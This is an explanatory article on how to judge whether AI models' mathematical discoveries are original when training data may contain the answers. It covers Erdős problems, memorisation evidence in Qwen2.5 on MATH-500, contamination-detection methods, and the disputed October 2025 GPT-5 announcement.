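# Whether an AI model's research result is original when its training data may contain the answer

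## What "original" means for a model, and how earlier work can reach it

By 2026, large language models were solving problems that mathematicians had left open for decades. These models learn to predict text from a huge body of writing that includes much of the published literature, so a correct answer alone does not show whether the model worked it out or had already seen it in training. Anyone who wants to credit a discovery or judge what a model can do has to find out which.

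Suppose a mathematician gives a model a problem that a public website lists as open, and colleagues confirm that the model's proof is correct. Somebody may have published the same proof forty years ago in a journal that the website's editors never searched but that was in the training text. The earlier proof may have been in Russian, or a solution to an olympiad problem, or a remark in a paper about something else. The company that built the model may have added the solution in a later round of training. If the model had web access, it may have found the proof just before answering. The mathematician may have unknowingly included the decisive step in the question. Or the model may have assembled the proof from standard techniques, or come up with a new idea.

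Researchers call it contamination when a problem, its answer or a close variant appears in the training data or in material the model reads during the task. Contamination may lead to memorisation, in which the model reproduces the text or its content instead of deriving the answer.

A problem labeled "open" may already have a published solution. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions, and AI developers have used it heavily as a source of unsolved problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 problems that the site labeled "open". They quote a rule of thumb that the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and did not find one.

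### New to the world and new to the model

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, distinguishes two senses of "new" in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative when it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it earlier. An idea is historically creative when, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. A child who works out something that has been in textbooks for years is creative only in the psychological sense. Boden treats historical creativity as a special case of psychological creativity, since an idea that nobody had before is also new to the person who has it.

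That holds for a single idea, but a research result has parts, so it can be new in either sense without being entirely new in the other, which goes further than Boden did. A model that derives a theorem without access to the old paper containing it has made an independent rediscovery, which is new to the model but not to the world. A model can also prove a theorem that nobody had stated by using a trick from its training text, in which case the theorem is new to the world even though the hard part of the proof was not new to the model.

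An editor deciding who solved a problem first cares about the historical sense, which can be checked against the literature with effort. Someone who wants to know whether the model will solve the next problem cares about the psychological sense, which a literature search can't settle. Feng and colleagues faced this difficulty when they found published solutions to three Erdős problems after their agent had solved them. They read the agent's reasoning logs, saw no sign that it had taken the solutions directly from the literature, and classified the three as "independent rediscovery". They also acknowledged that the model might have absorbed the solutions in training or through intermediate sources. If independent rediscovery strictly requires that the model had no access to the solutions, the label is unproven.

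### How outside material gets in

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a huge corpus. All later training is called fine-tuning, or post-training, and uses worked examples, human ratings, or tasks that a program grades. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and may release several of them over time.

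A model's training data can include more than published literature. Anthropic (2026) reports that it pretrained Claude Opus 5.5 on public text from the internet, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic data generated by other models. User data can include unpublished arguments. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof concerns mathematicians who had used the company's tools. Earlier work can also reach a model less obviously through synthetic data, since one model can learn a proof from a paper and reproduce it without the author's name in text used to train another.

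Observers disagree about whether models keep changing after release. Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician, argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) that developers update most major models continuously, so even the team that ran an experiment may be unable to repeat it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that the vast majority of providers version their models and don't change the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, after release. Both may be right if a dated version stays fixed while the chat product with the family name switches to a newer one. The exact version therefore matters to an originality claim, but announcements often omit it.

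A model may also encounter relevant material after training, when it works as an agent (using tools over many steps) and searches the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of such exposure on test questions. At the mildest level, the search results contain URLs that reveal the test's name or the question's number. At the second, the agent finds the article the question was based on, which greatly narrows the search. At the most severe, it opens a page containing both the question and the answer, so it only has to look the answer up.

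A user who supplies a lemma in the prompt has plainly contributed to the result, but the wording of a question can also leak information. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking a model, in 2025, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the model can tell that the asker already knows the answer, it can infer "no", because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. In mathematics, "prove this" suggests that the statement is true, while "prove or disprove this" does not, and news that somebody has succeeded suggests that a proof is within reach. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), observed that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first.

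### What a training cutoff leaves out

The usual defence against a charge of contamination is that the answer was published after the model's training cutoff, the date after which no text is supposed to have entered its training data. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) lists the developers' own cutoff dates, which are June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30 April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its test uses biomedical studies that first appeared between July and September 2026, after the cutoff of every model examined. Li and colleagues still warn that the dates do not establish the absence of earlier exposure "through all training or post-training data".

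Developers do not publish a model's cutoff date to show which results it could have seen in training. As Paleka and colleagues point out, the date is meant to warn users where the model's answers become unreliable, and it may cover only pretraining, while the human ratings used in fine-tuning come from later months. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving two dates. Its *Models overview* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff" for the broader range of data used. For one earlier Claude model, these were August 2025 and January 2026, so a proof from October 2025 would fall between them.

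Asking a model for its training cutoff is no help. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated models' cutoffs from the date after which they no longer answer questions about events well. Grok-4 did well on events up to late 2024 but gave its cutoff as November 2023. Paleka and colleagues describe a less clear case. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, denied knowing about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They do not call this a leak, because in October the press had already discussed a possible visit and the model could have guessed.

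*WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting, treats the cutoff as only a "coarse proxy" for what a model's parameters hold. The model's release date is a firmer limit on training, provided the weights stay fixed afterwards. Neither date limits what the model can get from web search or the prompt, and restricting a search by date is unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, asking only for pages from before October 2024, and got a page dated January 2024 that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October.

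A training cutoff, whatever its date, rules out only solutions that appeared after it. A problem that seems open may have been solved much earlier, for example in a 1975 paper that nobody remembers, and the model's training data may include that solution.

Fine-tuning makes originality especially hard to judge once a problem is public. Suppose a problem starts to circulate in March, and a model's April checkpoint fails on it. In May a mathematician posts a solution, and the August checkpoint, with the same stated cutoff, solves the problem. The model may have become better at mathematics, or the developer may have fine-tuned it on the posted solution, on a reworded copy, or on the bare problem with an automatic grader. Training with a grader doesn't require a human solution. The model makes many attempts, training strengthens whatever the grader accepts, and the August answer comes from that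 earlier search. An outsider who sees only the April failure and the August success can't tell which of these happened, so the success is almost no evidence of how the model would do on a fresh problem.

Standard filters miss training items that restate a test question in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the whole post-training dataset of the open model Olmo 3 for these reworded copies, then fine-tuned models on such items. Scores rose even on held-out questions from the same test, and at realistic rates of contamination the rise could match or exceed the effect of exact copies. Training on items that only resembled the test questions brought no such gain.

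In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) propose a partial remedy for their own benchmark of 68 Erdős conjectures, none of which had a known proof in August 2026. Once someone settles a conjecture, evaluators can drop it from any comparison that includes a model with a later training cutoff, though how well this works depends on how accurate the cutoff dates are.

### Grades of overlap

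Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum, whereas the discussion so far has treated "the solution" as one fixed thing that is either in the data or absent from it. Their spectrum runs from reproducing a solution in the literature towards recombining known results and techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. The Erdős problems, many of which turned out to have published solutions, provide real examples of much of this range.

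A verbatim copy is the easiest to detect, because a text search will find it if the data is accessible. Many tools miss paraphrases. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) points out that novelty measures based on shared strings of words may count a paraphrase as new. Translations are even harder to detect. Mossel notes that a result may be in the training data in another formulation or language, where people would struggle to find it even with the full dataset.

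In other cases, the earlier text does not contain the same problem. Feng and colleagues' agent found a counterexample for Erdős problem 397, which later turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 652 reduces immediately to results already in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have realised that they had resolved a question of Erdős. Feng and colleagues think it "highly plausible" that humans found even the AI solutions with no precedent yet identified years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and did not consider them worth publishing.

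At the far end is idea-level overlap, where the finished result is new but its decisive steps appear in earlier work that the model may have seen. For problem 1051, Feng and colleagues could find no human argument that had obviously inspired their agent's proof, though the proof does use the classical technique of passing to the tail of a series and applying a criterion due to Mahler. This hardly seems to count against the proof, since mathematicians work this way all the time, and Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of the three main forms of creativity. In such cases, the remaining dispute is over how much of the difficulty the borrowed idea had already removed, and whether anyone credited it. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one, because a small tweak that everybody had missed can solve even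 a famous problem.

### How much one success proves

The strength of a success as evidence depends on how often it would happen anyway. Call a model "able" if it can solve problems of this kind without having seen the solution. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio:

P(solved | able) / P(solved | not able)

The numerator is the chance that a model with the ability solves the problem, and the denominator is the chance that a model without it does. A model without the ability succeeds mainly by recall, so the denominator is roughly c × r, where c is the chance that the solution was in the training data and r is the chance that the model recalls a solution that was in the data.

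The ratio depends heavily on c. Suppose an able model solves the problem with probability 0.6. If c = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the denominator is 0.15 and the ratio is 4. If c = 0.01 and r stays the same, the denominator is 0.005 and the ratio is 120. A reader who gave the model a 20% chance of being able before the test should raise that to 50% in the first case and about 97% in the second, even though the proof is the same and only the history of the data differs.

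Web access can undo a careful training cutoff, because the model may find the answer online. A model will almost certainly recall the answer from a page it has just opened, so r is about 1. If the second case includes a 5% chance of finding such a page, the denominator rises from 0.005 to 0.055 and the ratio drops from 120 to about 11.

The formula also leaves out guessing. This hardly matters for a long proof, but it matters a great deal for a finding with only two possible outcomes. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it matched the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that were not null results. The ratio cannot exceed 2 on a yes-or-no question where blind guessing succeeds half the time, however clean the data is.

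Reporting successes selectively weakens the evidence in a similar way. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that announcements of AI results often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the degree of contamination with earlier literature. In the favourable case above, a model without the ability has a 0.005 chance of solving a problem by recall. If it tries 700 independent problems, it will recall about 3.5 solutions on average and has a 97% chance of recalling at least one. A report that the model solved an open problem is then almost worthless as evidence unless the failures are reported too.

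A high ratio is also evidence about the model, and only indirectly about the particular proof, because able models recall solutions too. With c = 0.3 and r = 0.5, an able model would recall the solution in 15% of all attempts and succeed in 60%, so a quarter of its successes would involve recall. Determining where one proof came from requires its provenance, the documented path from sources, data and prompts to the result.

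Outsiders can seldom estimate these quantities. Mossel asks developers to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the full transcript of prompts and replies, and notes that no major commercial model comes with its training data. The request is sound, but Mossel also distinguishes reasoning from plagiarism by whether someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data. That test is not enough, because finding a near-duplicate raises c to 1 but does not determine r. The value of c also depends on the grade of overlap. It might be 0.01 for a complete published proof and 0.9 for the main idea. A ratio of 120 against recall of the proof would then be no evidence that the idea was the model's own.

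### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom use it with a program called Comparator, which accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement they set and uses only permitted axioms. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, must also recheck the whole proof from scratch. A proof that passes is correct, whether a person or a model wrote it.

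Passing Lean's check doesn't show where a proof came from. A model could submit the same file whether it copied the argument from a 1981 paper or invented it. Translating the proof into Lean may even remove the phrasing and citations that could have led a reader to the source. Tao thinks authors should withhold a result, even a formally verified one, until they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it with proper attribution.

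*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) writes up a Lean proof by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, and presents the problem as the first on Bloom's site that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution found. Lean verified that the proof is correct, but people had to vouch for the AI's autonomy and the absence of a known earlier solution. A contributor known as KoishiChan, who had often located earlier literature for problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched and found none for this one, and Tao supported the claim that the AI systems had worked autonomously. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result and is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. It appears to draw on previous work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

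## Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 test: detecting memorised problems from outside

People who can't search a model's training data have to infer what was in it from how the model behaves. In 2025 several research groups tried this on Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download the models, but Alibaba has not published their training data. The groups wanted to explain a puzzling training result.

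### Training on random grades

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards fine-tunes a model using an automatic grader, which gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure with deliberately faulty grading. One version decided each reward by coin toss. Another rewarded only answers that matched an incorrect label.

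Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from a collection published in 2021. Training it with correct grades raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Grades based on wrong labels raised it by 24.1 points, and grades assigned by coin toss raised it by 21.4. The same bad grades did little for Meta's Llama 3 models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2, and sometimes made them worse.

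Shao and colleagues thought the training brought out a habit that Qwen2.5-Math already had. The model often writes Python code in its solutions, although it cannot run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even when the grading was faulty.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could reinforce what a model already tends to write. The training algorithm, GRPO, has a clipping rule that limits how far one round of updates can shift the probability of a token (a word or part of one). Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20%. A token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards seldom push it out of that range, so they have almost no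 net effect. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, so on average the updates make this already likely token more likely.

The two groups disagree about what that is. Shao and colleagues think it is a style of reasoning, while Wu and colleagues think it is remembered answers. One result in *Spurious Rewards* had already suggested memory. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random and wrong grades each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, written after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study, grading other than correct grading changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, though, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

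### Showing the model part of a problem

Wu and colleagues tested directly whether the model had memorised the problems. They gave it the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem's text, without the usual chat formatting, and had it continue by generating the most probable token at each step. They then checked whether the continuation matched the missing text exactly and whether the model went on to give the correct answer.

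One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the opening, which stops before 2^24 appears, Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued the same opening as a multiple-choice question about divisors. A model can't work out the missing number from the opening, however good it is at mathematics.

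The rates below, in per cent, are for models that saw the first 60% of each problem.

| Test | Text completed exactly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Text completed exactly, Llama3.1-8B | Correct answer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct answer, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
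| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Qwen's completion rate drops to zero on the two tests that appeared after its release. It also completes almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, so a test's age alone doesn't explain the pattern. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 13.3% of the problems correctly whether it saw the whole text or only 40% of it.

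The answer columns are weaker evidence of memorisation than they look. Under the same settings, Llama3.1-8B answers only 1.6% of the *complete* MATH-500 problems, so its 2.4% on truncated ones can't show whether it memorised any. A fairer comparison is Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, which answers 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones. Either it has seen some of the problems too, or it can guess how they continue, as people often can. A model is much less likely to complete the text exactly by luck, but this measure also needs a baseline. When the models saw 80% of each problem, Qwen and Llama both completed 5% of LiveMathBench exactly, presumably because some endings are predictable.

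### A clean control, and what it left open

Qwen2.5 might still have gained from bad grades because it was better at mathematics, and almost any training would bring that ability out. To distinguish this explanation from memorisation, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation, which builds expressions of 1 to 20 steps by applying the four basic operations to whole numbers from 0 to 100 and to fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They generated the problems after Qwen2.5's release, so its training data can't have contained them.

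The answers often have long decimals, and a model graded 0 or 1 would almost never earn a reward. They therefore graded by closeness:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the right one, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and scored higher than the untrained model did with the best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse.

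Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination, not mathematical strength. The control supports this, but its problems are both new and of a different kind. They test long decimal arithmetic instead of competition mathematics, and a useful reasoning habit might help with one but not the other.

Their measurements also suggest that part of the effect arises because the official chat formatting lowers the model's starting score. On complete MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 50.6% with that formatting and 72.2% without it. In *Spurious Rewards*, training with rewards assigned by coin toss raised the model's score from 49.4% to 70.8%, close to its untrained score without the formatting. Training with correct grading raised it to 78.5%, a real improvement over either baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly think the gains reported in several reinforcement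 learning papers were measured from baselines that were too low.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of Qwen2.5 and describes it as a switch from reasoning to memorisation. By contrast, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train models on strings of random tokens instead of real questions. The outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the string, and this was true of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. This suggests that an instruction can bring out some ability even when there is no real problem to remember. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, gives three possible explanations (clipping that amplifies code-style reasoning, contamination, and model strength) and calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

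The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 is strong. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that even the technical report for Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation parts of the MATH dataset closely resemble each other. The evidence that this memory caused the gains from random grades is much weaker. Disputes over research results face the same difficulty, because a model may have been exposed to an answer without recalling it.

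### Searching the training data

A developer, or anyone studying a model with open data, can search the training corpus for a problem. The usual search returns documents that share a long enough run of characters or words with the problem. OpenAI used a run of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta used eight tokens for Llama 3. A match is good evidence that the problem was in the training data, since anyone can read the document, but finding no match is poor evidence that it was absent.

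A search of the training data and a completion test can disagree even when both work as designed. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed why in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again. The new model still completed about 40% of them, because near copies and shorter fragments had survived the deletion and some passages, such as those that count upwards, were easy to predict anyway. Stricter deletion of partial matches cut the figure to about 1%. They also fine-tuned models to complete a chosen passage using data that had no run of words longer than a set length in common with it.

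Spiesberger and colleagues measured how poorly word matching detects reworded problems. They searched Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. For the training items nearest to each test question, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one such item for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming-contest test, and for all of MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. They then ran standard filters on these pairs. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

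Some of this overlap is unsurprising. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and a large body of code is very likely to contain one. Easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have a reworded copy, so the rate of such copies is probably far lower for open research problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to about 86%. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed in four reworded copies of each chosen question per 10,000 training examples, which is the rate at which they estimate such copies occur naturally for MBPP. Olmo 3 and two newer Qwen models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than after fine-tuning without the copies. Even a question that its author has kept secret can therefore become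 easier for a model if the training data contains rewordings of other questions from the same test.

The effect does not appear on every test. Reworded copies barely helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and one way of rewording them lowered the score by more than eight points. The gain on MBPP carried over to another programming test, HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program than contamination.

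Better search tools close part of the gap. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search for approximate matches across trillions of tokens and lists 36 test questions that only the approximate search flagged. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's output and finds the training documents that share its longest word-for-word passages. This requires a complete, searchable training corpus, so it works for open models such as OLMo but not for the closed models behind most well-known research claims.

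Small changes of notation also make OLMoTrace less accurate. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each renamed variable breaks the matching passage, leaving short fragments that many documents share. A proof that uses different letters from its source would probably cause the same problem.

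### Reading the model's probabilities

Membership inference estimates how likely a text is to have been in a model's training data, without access to that data. It computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. The simplest score is the average negative log-probability of all the tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used refinement, Min-K% Prob, which averages over only the least probable tokens. It assumes that a text outside the training data will contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

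Researchers judge such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. A large model is trained on most of its text only a few times, so each text has little effect on the model. "New" texts also often overlap with texts in the training data, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

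More effort has helped only somewhat. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used LiRA, one of the strongest known methods, which trains many reference models for comparison. Its AUROC stayed below 70% in practical settings. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% averages 62.3% over five older open models on the shortest passages, and 58.1% when those passages are paraphrased.

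At 70%, the test gives only weak evidence about a single text. Suppose that scores for seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, and that an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular proof was in the training data. If the proof gets the average score of a seen text, the investigator should raise that estimate to about 36%. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that the approach works when an investigator tests many documents together, because weak signals add up. That helps a publisher who suspects that a developer used its whole catalogue, but it is of little use to someone asking about one theorem.

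Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to get firmer evidence about a whole benchmark. The order in which a benchmark lists its questions is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the benchmark has no reason to prefer the published order. Their test splits the questions into blocks and computes for each block

s = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled order)

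where p is the probability the model assigns to the whole block of text. If s is above zero by more than chance allows across the blocks, the model has probably seen the file. Unlike the other methods, this one comes with a mathematical guarantee on how often it will wrongly accuse a clean model, provided the order really was arbitrary.

They checked the test by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data to which they had added ten benchmarks, repeated between 1 and 100 times. The test reliably detected benchmarks that appeared at least ten times and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little sign of widespread contamination. However, the test depends on a model remembering the order of the questions, so it misses questions that entered the training data one by one or in shuffled order. For the same reason, it cannot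 show whether a model has memorised a single research problem.

### How later training hides the traces

Most of these methods date from a time when training was almost entirely pretraining. Current models also undergo long fine-tuning to reason step by step, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested how this affects ten detectors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean data plus worked answers to half the questions from each of six benchmarks. This raised its average score by 8.8 points over fine-tuning on clean data alone. Several detectors detected the contamination, with LiRA reaching an AUROC of 89.1% and Min-K% 75.0%.

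Then they briefly trained the contaminated model with reinforcement learning on clean problems. LiRA fell to 80.1% and Min-K% to 61.3%, and after 156 training steps the detectors that need no reference model did little better than guessing. The model still retained the questions, since it averaged 45.6%, against 40.5% for a clean model given the same training. Additional fine-tuning on clean worked answers did not hide the contamination, so something specific to reinforcement learning did.

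Wang and colleagues trace the detectors' loss of accuracy to the clipping rule, which also figures in the dispute over random grades. Detectors look for a gap between the model's confidence on questions it has seen and its confidence on similar ones it hasn't. Clipped training raises confidence faster on the unseen questions, which closes the gap. Without clipping, the AUROC of a simple detector fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. Developers use clipping to keep training stable, so they can unintentionally erase evidence that a model has seen the test questions.

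Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues took four models that could already reason at length and fine-tuned them only on the chosen benchmark questions, with full worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. LiRA averaged 58.7%, and nearly all the other detectors, including the completion test, averaged between 50% and 57%, which is close to guessing. The models had become more confident on the unseen half of the questions as well as the half used for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the knowledge and methods in the solutions instead of the exact wording.

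The tables in *Reasoning or Memorization?* give a similar reason for caution about the completion test. Qwen3-14B-Base, a later Alibaba model, completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly when given 60% of each. Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba made by training the base model further, completed 7.4%. The further training can't have removed anything from the pretraining data. Part of the drop may come from testing a chat model without its chat formatting, but anyone testing only Qwen3-14B this way would have found much weaker evidence of the same exposure.

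Wang and colleagues ask developers to release more intermediate checkpoints, so that outsiders can test a model before later training hides signs of contamination. This would have helped with Qwen3, whose base model is public, but not with models contaminated in the final stage of training.

### One proof instead of a benchmark

The Qwen2.5 case was unusually favourable to investigators. They had 500 suspect problems with known wording, freely available models, and newer tests for comparison. A claim that a model has made a discovery usually concerns one result from a closed model. Investigators then have no corpus to search, and the developer may not reveal the probabilities needed for membership inference and the order test.

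Some methods, such as the completion test, need only the model's output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes another, which samples many continuations of a text's opening and measures how much they overlap with the real ending. Both require the investigator to have the suspected source already, so neither can uncover a source the investigator doesn't know about. For example, an investigator would need to have a forgotten 1975 paper in order to type in its first half and see how the model continues it.

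Even when the paper is available, these tests check for its wording. If only the decisive idea in a result is old, the wording may have nothing in common with the source. A model could have learned a useful substitution from a paper on a different problem and still be unable to complete any sentence from that paper. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used comes closest to testing for ideas, because it can count a training item as a match if the item supplies the key insight. But it is given only the items that the embedding search ranked as similar, and these would probably not include a paper on another subject.

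## GPT-5 and the Erdős problems: solutions that were already in print

The tests on Qwen2.5 work only if the investigator already has the suspected source. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. GPT-5 had supplied the sources itself, so nobody had to search for them, and the dispute was over the word "solved". Later claims about Erdős problems were harder to settle because the models produced proofs, often without citing a source.

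### The announcement of October 2025

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, had been searching by hand for published solutions to problems on Bloom's website. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney then tried ChatGPT, which answered with a reference. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 Pro found the solution to this problem, number 339, on the first query, using only a screenshot of the problem's page.

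Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted the news on X on 12 October. According to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), he called the model "superhuman at literature search" and put "solved" in quotation marks because the solution was 20 years old. Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI who had joined Sawhney in the search, then reported solutions to ten problems that the site "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades.

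Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom did not know about. Futurism quotes Bloom as saying that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom was unaware of a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake, and criticises Bubeck for also using the phrase "found solutions" despite knowing what GPT-5 had contributed.

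GPT-5 had named the papers containing the solutions, and the first post about problem 339 said so. People overstated the claim as they repeated it, going from "solved" in quotation marks to "listed as open" to "previously unsolved". In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrongly blamed the model for passing off other people's answers as its own.

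### Searches that succeed and searches that fail

Some of the papers GPT-5 found would have been very hard to find with an ordinary search engine. Problem 515 is whether, for every non-polynomial function f that is differentiable on the whole complex plane, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. A 1984 paper answers a more general question about integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function. Setting F = λ log|f| gives Erdős's integral, but the paper mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke. The paper's reviewer for the database MathSciNet overlooked the comment, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated for Sawhney and Sellke.

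In one case GPT-5 added a step to a published result. Problem 750 is to find a graph that needs infinitely many colours, yet in which any m vertices include nearly m/2 with no edges between them. A 1982 paper proves something slightly different, that any m vertices contain a bipartite subgraph with at least (1 − ε)m vertices. A bipartite graph splits into two sides with no edges inside either, so the larger side is a set of at least (1 − ε)m/2 vertices with no edges between them. GPT-5 made this easy deduction while searching. The deduction gave a partial result on the problem, and Bubeck and colleagues believe it was the model's own reasoning.

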